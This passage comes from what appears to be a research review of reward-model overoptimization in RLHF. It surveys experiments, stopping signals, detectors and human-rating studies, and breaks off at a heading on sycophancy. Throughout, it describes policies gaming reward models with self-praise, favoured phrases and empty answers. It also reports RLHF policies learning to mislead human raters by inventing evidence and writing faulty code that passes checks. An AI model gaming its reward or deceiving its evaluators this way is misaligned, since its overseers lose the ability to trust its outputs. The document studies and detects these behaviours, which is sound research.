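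| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

At first, extra samples mostly replace B with A. By $n=4$ that improvement is nearly complete, and further samples mainly raise the chance of finding C. Between 4 and 100 samples, proxy reward rises by only 0.024 while true quality falls by 0.378.

The ideal policy under a KL penalty follows the same pattern. As the penalty weakens, true quality rises to 0.86 at a strength of about 0.035, then falls to 0.55 at 0.005. Even a policy that always produces C has a KL divergence of only $\log 50$, or 3.9 nats, from the initial policy. All the scores lie between 0.48 and 0.64, so there is no heavy tail, and C is an uncommon but ordinary output of the initial policy.

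The example shows that one kind of output that is bad, rare and slightly overrated can be enough to cause a decline, but it does not show how often real reward models make such errors. It also makes the extremal effect harder to distinguish from ordinary error. About 4% of random training pairs would contain C, so the reward model would have seen it, but selecting from 100 samples per prompt makes it the usual answer.

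### Accuracy on unfamiliar outputs

The most common explanation for the downturn is that optimization pushes the policy toward off-distribution outputs, which the reward model never learned to judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by sorting a policy's answers according to how much they resembled the reward model's training data.

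The reward model was also trained to predict the next token in the answers in its training data. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability is above one in 10,000. An answer counts as unsupported if it contains even one token below that threshold.

An 8-billion-parameter gold model relabelled 30,000 preference pairs for training the proxies. The team then optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO in three runs with different random seeds. They paired each answer from these runs with the initial policy's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same answer.

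| Run | Proxy accuracy, supported answers | Proxy accuracy, unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Accuracy on supported answers was about the same as on the held-out test set. On unsupported answers, it was much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

The off-distribution account predicts this gap in accuracy, but other explanations fit it too. Late in a run, the proxy probably scores the policy's new answer higher in almost every pair, because training has raised that score so much. Accuracy is then the share of pairs in which the gold model also scores the new answer higher. If unsupported answers come mostly from late in the run, their low accuracy may just be another measure of the decline in gold reward.

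Length is a second complication, because longer answers have more chances to include an unsupported token. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being unsupported, 10% of 100-token answers would count as unsupported, compared with 39% of 500-token answers. Answers under ordinary PPO grew almost to the maximum length in these experiments, so the unsupported group probably contained more long answers. A reward model that overrates length would do badly on that group even if every word in it were familiar.

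### Blocking unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues also intervened on the supposed cause, which provides better evidence. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), changes the network that PPO uses to predict future reward. Supported tokens keep their usual value, but unsupported tokens get a fixed low value, so the policy learns to avoid them. BSPO doesn't change the proxy's scores for finished answers.

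Gold reward kept rising throughout training under BSPO with proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, while it turned down under most of the other methods tested. Unsupported tokens stayed rare under BSPO and increased sharply in the runs that overoptimized. The result also held with 15% of the labels flipped.

Policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty began to overoptimize at KL divergences that BSPO policies exceeded without a decline in true quality. This suggests that the direction in which a policy moves matters more than the distance. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the initial policy, including moves towards good answers that the reward model can judge accurately.

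In another test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model as the judge of quality, and the reward model was trained on an existing preference dataset instead of gold labels. Ordinary PPO's win rate against the initial policy fell from 51% halfway through training to 47% at the end, while BSPO's rose from 58% to 62%. The fall under PPO is small, but it is in the same direction as the result with the gold model.

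The BSPO intervention does not settle why true quality turns down, because it also kept answers much shorter than ordinary PPO did. If the reward model's main error was a preference for length, any method that kept answers short would have helped. BSPO was also sensitive to its threshold, improving more slowly at one in 1,000 and one in 10 million than at values in between. And even if gold reward rises throughout a run, it may still peak with more training.

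### Correcting the reward model for the shift

Ackermann and colleagues make the off-distribution account more precise. A reward model with limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training makes it as accurate as possible on the outputs in its data, which usually come from the initial policy. Once the policy has changed, different parameters for the same network would fit its outputs better. Even unlimited labels on the initial policy's outputs would not fix this, because training would still choose the parameters that best fit those outputs.

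Their remedy reuses the old labels but gives each pair a new weight,

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y_r\mid x)},$$

so that pairs count for more if the current policy is likely to produce them. The team retrains the reward model with these weights, continues optimizing the policy, and repeats.

The first test of reweighting used a toy task in which the policy chose a point on a plane and the reward model had only four hidden units. The original reward model quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved, and true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds. The small network makes the effect easy to see, but it also guarantees the shortage of capacity that the explanation relies on.

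The method also worked on language models. On the Reddit summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with it beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% under ordinary PPO. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the summaries, and both figures are averages over three random seeds. Gains were smaller on a chatbot task, at about three to four percentage points.

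However, much of the improvement had little to do with the reward model. In each new round, the team also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. They tested this change on its own with the original reward model, using a single seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
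| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. It let the policy optimize further against the same uncorrected reward model, and quality improved. The penalty had therefore probably kept ordinary PPO from reaching its peak quality in this setting.

The reweighting was also very mild. Exact weights vary so widely that they make training unstable, so the team raised them to the power of 0.001. With this exponent, a pair that has become a million times less probable keeps about 99% of its weight. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement in single-seed tests. Some of the remaining gain might come from switching to a newly trained reward model, which may not share the exact errors that the policy had learned to exploit. Retraining with equal weights would test this.

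The study gives a sound argument that limited capacity can cause true quality to decline, and its method improves results. It gives weaker evidence that this mechanism causes the decline in large reward models.

### Why held-out accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs. In the three-output example, the proxy correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different outputs because most of them compare A with B, but it misranks every pair that includes C. Another proxy that misranked A and B more often but gave C a low score would have lower accuracy, but its best-of-n curve would not have to fall below the starting point.

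*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) found that scores on existing reward model benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of policies optimized against the same reward models. Benchmarks predicted overoptimization better when they compared many answers to each prompt and drew those answers from a variety of models, which helps to cover kinds of answer that a single pair from one policy would miss. They also predicted it better when the good and bad answers differed in little except correctness, which prevents a reward model from scoring well by relying on style.

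The designs that best predicted overoptimization were sometimes worse at predicting performance on particular tasks, and the team recommends against using the degree of overoptimization as the only target.

### Which explanation fits best

The evidence favours the explanation that true quality declines because the reward model's errors are concentrated in outputs that its training data cover poorly. Ordinary noise cannot produce a decline, and independent errors of any kind cannot produce the falls below the starting point. Heavy-tailed errors are a possible explanation in principle, but Kwa and colleagues did not find them in the reward models they tested. Dai and colleagues' results point to poor coverage, as does the benefit that Wolf and colleagues found from fresh data.

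It is less clear whether those outputs are entirely new to the reward model or merely rare. Best-of-n can only select answers that the initial policy produces, and gold reward still falls. In the original experiment, the proxies trained on 90,000 pairs, or 180,000 answers. Only about 180 would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompts, the range from which best-of-1,000 usually picks. Only about three would rank as high as a typical choice from 60,000 samples. A reward model can easily misjudge answers this rare, even when they are the same kind of text it was trained on. RL can go further and produce answers that would not appear in any realistic number of samples from the initial policy.

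An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding different labels to the same reward model. Researchers would train a policy past its peak, then have the gold model label three equally large sets of new pairs:

1. random outputs from the initial policy;
2. the initial policy's outputs with the highest proxy scores;
3. outputs from the policy that has passed its peak.

Researchers would add each set to the original data, retrain the reward model, and optimize the initial policy again. If all three sets delayed the downturn equally, the original problem would be a general shortage of labels. If the second and third worked equally well and the first did not, rare errors within the initial policy's range would be enough to explain the downturn. If only the third worked, the policy must have reached outputs that sampling from the initial policy does not produce.

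Repeating the test with a reward model as large as the gold model would show how much of the downturn depends on the reward model's limited capacity. Mathematics problems with known answers would be a good setting because they avoid a gold model's errors.

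## Detecting the downturn without gold labels

Outside experiments, developers have no gold reward to monitor, and the proxy reward doesn't show when to stop training. In the four main rubric runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training verifier's reward was highest at or within 25 steps of the final checkpoint. With the weak verifier, however, the panel's reward peaked in the middle of training.

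A useful stopping signal has to appear close to the peak in gold reward, without false alarms while quality is still improving. Only an experiment with a gold reward can test this. The test should measure how much gold reward is lost by stopping at the signal, as well as how many steps the signal is from the peak, because the curves are flat near the top and stopping 50 steps late may lose almost no reward.

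### The policy's own probabilities

Most developers already log the KL divergence from the initial policy. It generally keeps rising when true quality peaks, so they would have to choose a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the reward model and the training method. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, for example, BSPO policies kept improving at divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to decline.

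Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal with a turning point, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy answers normally with how it answers when it can read the rubric. For each of 300 test prompts, they add the rubric to the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. They then use the same policy to compute each answer's average log-probability per token, once with the rubric ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and once without it ($\ell_{\text{prompt}}$). The gap is the average difference,

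$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{prompt}}-\ell_{\text{rubric}}\right).$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative. If the log-probability averages −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.3 without it, then $\Delta=-0.5$, and a typical token is 61% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to give such answers without the rubric, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. If the policy starts to learn answers that merely satisfy a lenient verifier, $\Delta$ should level off or fall.

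Within each of the four runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, although 100 steps is about a fifth of a run. With the strong verifier, $\Delta$ kept rising until near the end, so it did not falsely indicate an early downturn.

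The team also measured the gap for its three policy sizes, each trained once on medical questions with the weak verifier.

| Policy size (parameters) | Peak of Δ (step) | Peak of panel reward (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 325 | 400 |

The exact match for the smallest policy is partly luck, because the panel's reward was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350. For the largest policy, $\Delta$ peaked while the panel's reward was still rising, a mild false alarm. Stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% of panel reward (apparently percentage points), compared with 0.45–1.81% for stopping at the highest proxy reward. The 7-billion-parameter policy gained about 13 points, so the loss avoided was modest by comparison.

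The gap would be misleading if it closed because the answers written with the rubric had become worse. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, about twice the best score the policy reached without the rubric. Growing length doesn't explain the closing gap either. Medical answers grew more with the weak verifier (to 4.1 times their original length) than with the strong one (2.8 times), but the gap stalled with the weak verifier.

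The signal requires a rubric and a policy that can follow it, and the signal cannot measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, $\Delta$ was still improving late in training, but judges without the rubric mostly preferred the initial policy's answers.

### Activations inside the models

Overoptimized answers may also look unusual inside a reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each output into a short internal representation. If $X$ is a pair of outputs, $S$ its representation and $Y$ the preference label, training approximately maximizes

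$$I(S;Y)-\gamma\,I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The term $I(S;Y)$ rewards keeping information that predicts the label, and the other term, with weight $\gamma$, penalizes keeping anything else about the outputs.

The team found that overoptimization coincided with many outliers in this compressed space, far from the outputs of the initial policy. Their Cluster Separation Index measures this separation. The outliers did not appear in reward models without the bottleneck, so a developer cannot simply apply the index to an existing reward model.

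Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the index with a statistical test. For an output with representation $s$, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the initial policy's outputs. This is a squared distance in standard deviations that allows for the cloud being wider in some directions than in others. If the cloud is normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The method flags an output when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. With a two-dimensional representation, that means $D^2>9.2$. The share of flagged outputs is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, which should be about 1% before training starts.

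The team tested the idea with four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify answers that exploited the reward model. Those answers consistently appeared as outliers, while the trained policy's normal answers stayed close to the initial policy's. This is evidence that the measure can find bad answers, although GPT-4 may miss some exploits. To signal when to stop training, the measure must also rise at the right time.

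A policy that learned a new and better way to answer could trigger a false alarm, because outputs can be far from those of the initial policy without being poor. A decline in quality could also go undetected. In the three-output example from Gans, training makes a bad but ordinary output of the initial policy more common. If that output lies inside the original cloud, a policy that produced only that output would have an outlier share of zero. The 2025 method also penalizes large distances during training, so a small distance is weaker independent evidence that the policy is safe.

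The policy's activations also carry information about quality. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of outputs with the same human preference label had more similar activations than pairs with different labels, especially in deeper layers. Outputs with similar activations also had similar reward scores. The team fed the activations into the reward model and kept updating a small part of that model during training, which raised win rates on a summarization task by 6.3%.

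This is a way to improve the reward model, not a test for the downturn. Human preference and the reward score disagree during overoptimization, so activations that correlate with both are useful for detection only if they follow human preference when the two disagree. The updates don't show which activations do this, because they use the output with the highest reward score in each group as the preferred one, and an overrated answer would therefore count as a good example.

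### Disagreement between reward models

A developer can train several reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds and track how much their scores differ on the policy's outputs. If an exploit depends on one model's accidental error, the other models should give it lower scores.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single formula that covers the usual cautious ways of combining the scores. With $K$ reward models giving scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the effective reward is

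$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

Here a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. The formula gives the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested.

If eight of ten reward models score an answer 3 and the other two score it 0, the mean score is 2.4 and the variance is 1.44.

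| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.26 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −1.20 |

The two methods agree when $\beta$ is large, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the variance penalty gives a lower score than any of the ten models. A developer could log the variance, or the difference between the mean and the effective reward, at each checkpoint. But if all ten models wrongly gave the answer 3 points, the variance would be zero and the effective reward would be 3 for every $\beta$. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.) reports that reward models in an ensemble can share failures in this way. Shared training data makes this likely, since every model can learn the same labelling bias. Ensembles that save compute by using one network with several small output layers probably share even more errors.

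The evidence for disagreement as a stopping signal is indirect. In the noisy-label runs by Coste and colleagues, cautious combinations of reward models worked where a simple average failed, so at least some of the models must have given the exploited answers lower scores. But disagreement could still rise before true quality peaks, because reward models may also disagree about good answers that are unfamiliar. Noisy labels increased disagreement from the start in Coste and colleagues' experiment, so a threshold chosen with clean labels could stop training too early with noisy ones.

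### Length, repetition and training logs

Length and repetition are very easy to measure, but length alone is a poor stopping signal. Answers also grew much longer in the medical run with the strong verifier, where the HealthBench score held up. Answers can also get shorter, as they did when the mathematics policy of Cheng and colleagues learned to write "Thank you" or nothing. Repetition is a clearer sign of trouble, but it may appear only after quality has fallen a long way, and many exploits don't involve it.

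An AI agent can search for less predictable changes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests such an agent on the six of its runs in which the policy exploited a planted bias. The agent reads the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from the training log, without access to the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early and late outputs, guesses what the policy is exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

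The table compares the better version of the detector, a general coding agent based on Claude Haiku, and a simple monitor that judges outputs from 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time.

| Planted bias | Reference start (step) | Detector | Coding agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 116 | 132 | 150 | 169 |
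| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 331 | 283 |
| HealthBench, favoured phrases | 91 | 86 | 100 | No alert |
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 | 75 | 101 | No alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 158 | No alert |

The detector was off by 20 steps on average and cost about $0.05 per run. Its largest error was in the format run, where the bias spread gradually and the reference start itself ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. The coding agent's worst error was a false alarm about length, raised 302 steps before the policy began to praise itself. Giving the simple monitor the total scores did not make it more accurate.

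A detector can correctly identify when a problem began but misidentify the problem itself. A second version of the detector, using another language model, dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but labelled it a formatting template. A developer who relied on that label would fix the wrong problem.

All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag a healthy run. The two runs in which the policy never exploited the planted bias would have been natural controls. The detector also worked from completed logs, so it could use late outputs to recognize early signs. That is enough for choosing a checkpoint after training, but the test doesn't show whether the detector would catch exploitation in time to stop a run. The reference dates mark when exploitation became noticeable, which can differ from when gold reward peaked.

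The method works best for exploits that leave a visible pattern, such as a repeated phrase. It would probably miss a policy that made more false medical claims in otherwise normal prose.

### Why a stopping rule may not carry over

A stopping threshold chosen for one reward model can fail with another, and the loss is greater when the threshold comes from a stronger reward model. For two of the made-up reward models in the earlier table on reward model size, gold reward peaks at 20 nats for the weaker one and 131 nats for the stronger one. Under the RL formula, stopping the weaker model's policy at 131 nats would keep only 16% of its peak gain, while stopping the stronger model's policy at 20 nats would keep about 76%.

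Signals with a turning point avoid this problem, but their usefulness still depends on the kind of error and the task. An ensemble might detect every downturn in an experiment with a synthetic gold model, yet miss one caused by a human labelling bias that all its members had learned. Counting words can reveal a favoured phrase in medical answers but has no obvious use for mathematics.

A team that tries 20 signals on six runs is also likely to find one that peaks at about the right time by chance. The team needs to test that signal on new runs, preferably with a different reward model and task.

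### Using a small budget of human labels

A developer can check whether quality has fallen with a few hundred new human comparisons, but that is too few to trace the whole curve. Raters see two checkpoints' answers to the same prompts, unlabeled and in random order. If the later checkpoint's true win rate is 40%, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a win rate of 45% takes about 780, though missing a decline that small does less harm.

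The comparisons can also narrow down where the peak is. Suppose quality has a single peak. If the later of two checkpoints is better, the peak must come after the earlier one, and if the earlier checkpoint is better, the peak must come before the later one. With 600 labels, a developer could make three comparisons of 200 each, using each result to choose the next pair of checkpoints.

Automatic signals can help developers decide when to use these labels. When the self-internalization gap changes direction or reward models start to disagree, the developer can compare the latest checkpoint with one from before the change. If raters clearly prefer the latest checkpoint, training can continue. The prompts for this comparison should be a random sample. Choosing the prompts on which reward models disagree most is a good way to find exploits, but it would distort the estimate of average quality.

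The developer can later use the same labels to help retrain the reward model, but will then need new ones to test the next policy, because the retrained model will have learned from the old ones.

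## Tests against human judgment

Gold-model experiments assume that human ratings of quality would start to fall at about the same point as the gold model's scores. The best-known studies in which people judged policies at several stages of optimization, published between 2020 and 2023, confirm the general pattern but contain too few measurements to check the fitted formulas. Later work found that people's approval can keep rising even when the answers have not improved.

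### Summaries rated by people

Stiennon and colleagues measured the rise and fall in quality with human labellers two years before Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a model. They trained PPO policies against an early version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and varied the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. Small reductions in the penalty greatly increased the KL divergence, from 3.8 nats at a penalty of 0.10 to 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05.

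The team published examples from an overoptimized policy at 250 nats. The summaries were long, badly written and full of quirks, but they still gave the gist of the post.

OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the peak for tasks such as summarization at around 10 nats under RL, a rule of thumb from a few projects. The final summarization policies were at 14 and 18 nats, and people still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones, choosing the smaller policy's 61% of the time and the larger policy's about 65% of the time after a correction for length. These results don't contradict the estimate, because a policy can be past its peak and still beat the human-written summaries. The final policies were also trained against a later reward model, itself trained on more data, which may have moved the peak.

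The same project tested whether a worse proxy peaks earlier. The team used best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples (6.6 nats) to optimize summaries for three reward models and for ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. People then judged the results. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a much lower level, than under any of the reward models.

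Labellers also gave similar ratings to best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policies had moved further from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues later found much the same when a gold reward model judged the outputs, so the result doesn't depend on using human judges.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their final reward models for specific errors that a policy could exploit, using pairs in which one summary was deliberately worse. In one test, they added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories that had been posted without a request for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 26% of the time. In another test, they compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller model scored the repeated title higher in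 15% of cases, while the larger model did so in 42%, even though it was more accurate overall.

Human ratings may also become less reliable as policies improve. Labellers agreed with one another on 69% of pairs from the small supervised model and on 60% of pairs from the larger policy trained with RL. The second figure has a standard error of about six points, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, researchers need more comparisons per checkpoint just where the quality curve starts to bend. Using the majority view of three labellers instead of a single label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

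### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

A cheaper check reuses existing human labels instead of collecting new ratings. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimized policies against a model from one half and scored the outputs with a model from the other. Both the reward models and the policies came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

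The two scores agreed early in training. In the main example, they began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples, with the reward model used for training giving the higher average score.

As with an ensemble, the comparison misses errors that the reward models share, and Bai and colleagues warn that this makes the experiment inconclusive. The comparison may also exaggerate the errors specific to each reward model, because each was trained on only half the data that a developer would normally use.

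The team concludes that larger reward models are more robust. One argument is that larger models gave more widely separated scores to policies of different sizes, but this measures how well they distinguish good policies from bad ones, not how well they resist exploitation. A comparison of training runs is more relevant. Smaller policies trained against reward models of their own size eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model, while policies of the same sizes did better when trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. This agrees with the gold-model experiments, though the evaluator was again a model, and it resembled the 52-billion-parameter reward model used in training.

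### Why reward rises in a straight line

Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They explain this by treating the trained policy as a small change to the initial one. Let the new probability of each output be $\pi_{\text{init}}(1+\varepsilon h)$, where $h$ shows which outputs become more or less likely and averages zero under the initial policy. For small $\varepsilon$,

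$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h),\qquad \text{gain in reward}=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,r).$$

The divergence is quadratic in $\varepsilon$ and the gain is linear. Eliminating $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\text{gain}\approx\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the initial policy and $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and the reward. With $\rho=1$, this equals the upper limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, about $1.41\,\sigma d$. Changes unrelated to the reward lower $\rho$, which fits the finding that PPO gains less than best-of-n at the same divergence.

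A change of ten nats averages only about 0.08 nats per token over an answer of 128 tokens, the usual limit in this project.

The reward in these plots is a reward model's score, so the straight line supports using $d$ as the variable but doesn't test the formulas for true quality. Those formulas curve downwards, and only human ratings could show whether people's judgments follow the same curve.

### What crowdworkers thought of the policies

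Bai and colleagues asked people to compare policies from several points in one training run. At each step of a conversation, crowdworkers chose between replies from two versions of the policy. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so the reward model's scores can be used to predict the crowdworkers' ratings.

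The policies improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Part of the gap arose because the policy wrote one reply to an existing conversation in training, but helped write the whole conversation with crowdworkers. When the team ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions were significantly closer to their ratings. Developers should therefore compare the reward model's scores with human ratings of the same outputs before blaming the reward model for a gap. The result is evidence that actual quality fell short of predictions, but not that it rose and then fell.

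The project tested best-of-n with up to 64 samples, or 3.2 nats, and the crowdworkers' ratings were still rising at that point. *WebGPT* (2021) also used at most 64 samples when choosing answers with best-of-n. Such small amounts of optimization are useful in practice, but gold reward often keeps rising well beyond them, so the lack of a decline doesn't show that human judgment differs from a gold model's.

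A better-controlled experiment tested the value of fresh data. The team trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from early models. It trained a second on the same number of comparisons, split equally among outputs from those early models, best-of-n outputs and outputs from policies already trained with RL. It then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data. Both reward models had the same amount of data, so the difference was due to the data's source. The gold-model experiments with repeated rounds could not show this as cleanly.

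Overoptimization can also affect one goal while another still has room to improve. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The reward model's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in its training data, but its helpfulness scores had not, so an average over both kinds of prompt could have hidden the problem. The labels had encouraged the exaggerated replies. For harmlessness, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but gave few examples of a good reply to a difficult request. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

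### How noisy a simulated labeller has to be

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Dubois, Li and colleagues, compared training on human labels with training on simulated labels, using general instructions. Methods that did well with simulated labels also tended to do well with human ones, which supports using simulation to compare methods.

The study also found that, with human labels and human judges, quality improved and then declined as policies were optimized further. The decline did not appear with labels from GPT-4 using a single prompt, but it did appear when the team used a varied group of simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of their labels at random.

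Gao and colleagues saw a clear decline with perfectly consistent labels, so a decline does not always require noisy labels. However, their reward models were much smaller than the gold model. With a more capable reward model, consistent labels could delay the peak beyond the range of an experiment, and researchers might wrongly conclude that human judges would see no decline either.

Matching human results by adding noise to a simulation is weaker evidence than predicting those results in advance. Adding noise to a quarter of the labels worked on one set of instructions, but the result doesn't show that the same amount would place the peak correctly for medical advice or computer code, where people disagree for different reasons.

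### When people approve of wrong answers

All of these studies treat human preference as the true measure of quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known correct answers. Models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

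After RLHF, the policies were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People also made more mistakes when judging the outputs, and the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. On the reading task, the policies learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. On the programming task, they produced faulty programs that passed the checks people tried.

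A simple formula shows how approval can rise without any improvement. Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $T$ the share of correct outputs that people approve and $F$ the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Overall approval is

$$A=cT+(1-c)F.$$

Suppose half of the outputs are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 60%. If people come to accept 64% of the wrong outputs, approval rises to 72% with no change in correctness. Even if correctness also drops to 40%, approval is still about 70%. A researcher who used approval as the gold reward would then record a ten-point improvement, although correctness had fallen by ten points.

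Standard gold-model experiments cannot detect wrong answers that fool the judge, because they count any answer that fools the gold model as good. Researchers can instead have a weak model label the data and check the results against known answers, but this only shows which errors the weak model misses, and finding the errors people miss when they have ten minutes to check an answer requires tests on people.

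A more accurate reward model would not help here, just as it would not with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, but giving raters more time or better tools could. The study's time limits were short, so its figures may overstate the errors of a careful expert, though they are realistic for paid labelling work. The study compared policies only before and after training, so it doesn't show when approval and correctness began to diverge.

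Reward models trained on human preferences can also make errors of this kind on human-written text. Bai and colleagues gave theirs a question about American presidential elections and two replies written by researchers. One reply admitted to not knowing the answer, while the other was fluent and claimed to have searched the web, but said that a candidate needs 250 electoral votes (the correct number is 270). The reward models strongly preferred the false reply. The team suspects that human-written text was unfamiliar to the models, so they may not have learned this error from the labels.

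### How far the synthetic results carry over

The human studies support several findings from gold-model experiments, but leave the numerical results untested.

| Finding with a gold model | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Quality rises, peaks and falls | Confirmed for summaries and general instructions |
| A better proxy allows a higher, later peak | Confirmed for reward models compared with ROUGE |
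| RL and best-of-n give similar quality at equal proxy reward | Confirmed for summaries |
| Labels on the policy's newer outputs help | Confirmed, with the amount of data held equal |
| Larger reward models withstand more optimization | Supported by reward models trained on human labels, but people did not rate the policies |
| The fitted values of α and β | Untested |
| Peak quality grows with the square root of log M | Untested, since a model supplied the labels |
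| Errors caused by biased or misled raters | Outside what the standard method can measure |

The synthetic method is useful because it gets the direction of these effects right wherever they can be checked against human data. It also lets researchers change one factor at a time and measure hundreds of points, which would be expensive with human labellers. The gold model's standard also stays the same throughout a project, whereas a labelling team changes as people join, leave and learn the task.

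A gold model's consistency is also the main argument against using one. It has a single set of preferences, which another neural network can learn to imitate closely. Human labels combine the views of many people, who may disagree for good reasons, and their choices may not fit on one scale. Bai and colleagues point out that if one policy leads a second by two points and the second leads a third by two, people may not prefer the first to the third by as much as a four-point lead implies. These differences could change the height and position of the peak in true quality.

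Synthetic results are therefore good evidence about which changes help, but poor evidence about when to stop training. They are also more convincing when a method fails than when it succeeds. A method that overoptimizes against clean, consistent labels will probably do so with human labels too, but one that passes the synthetic test has not been tested with noisy or misled raters.

Testing the formulas with human raters would be expensive but possible. At about 2,400 comparisons per point, rating six checkpoints for each of two reward model sizes would take 28,800 comparisons, less than half the number that Stiennon and colleagues released. Testing the data law at four dataset sizes, again with six checkpoints each, would take 57,600. Researchers could convert the win rates to scores with the Bradley–Terry model and fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before. If the tasks had known answers, they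 could use the same ratings to check whether people's approval keeps rising after correctness has peaked.

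## What developers have reported from deployed models

Almost all the evidence about overoptimization in deployed systems comes from their developers. They have described several failures in detail but have rarely measured quality at more than one level of optimization.

### Sycophancy in an early production model

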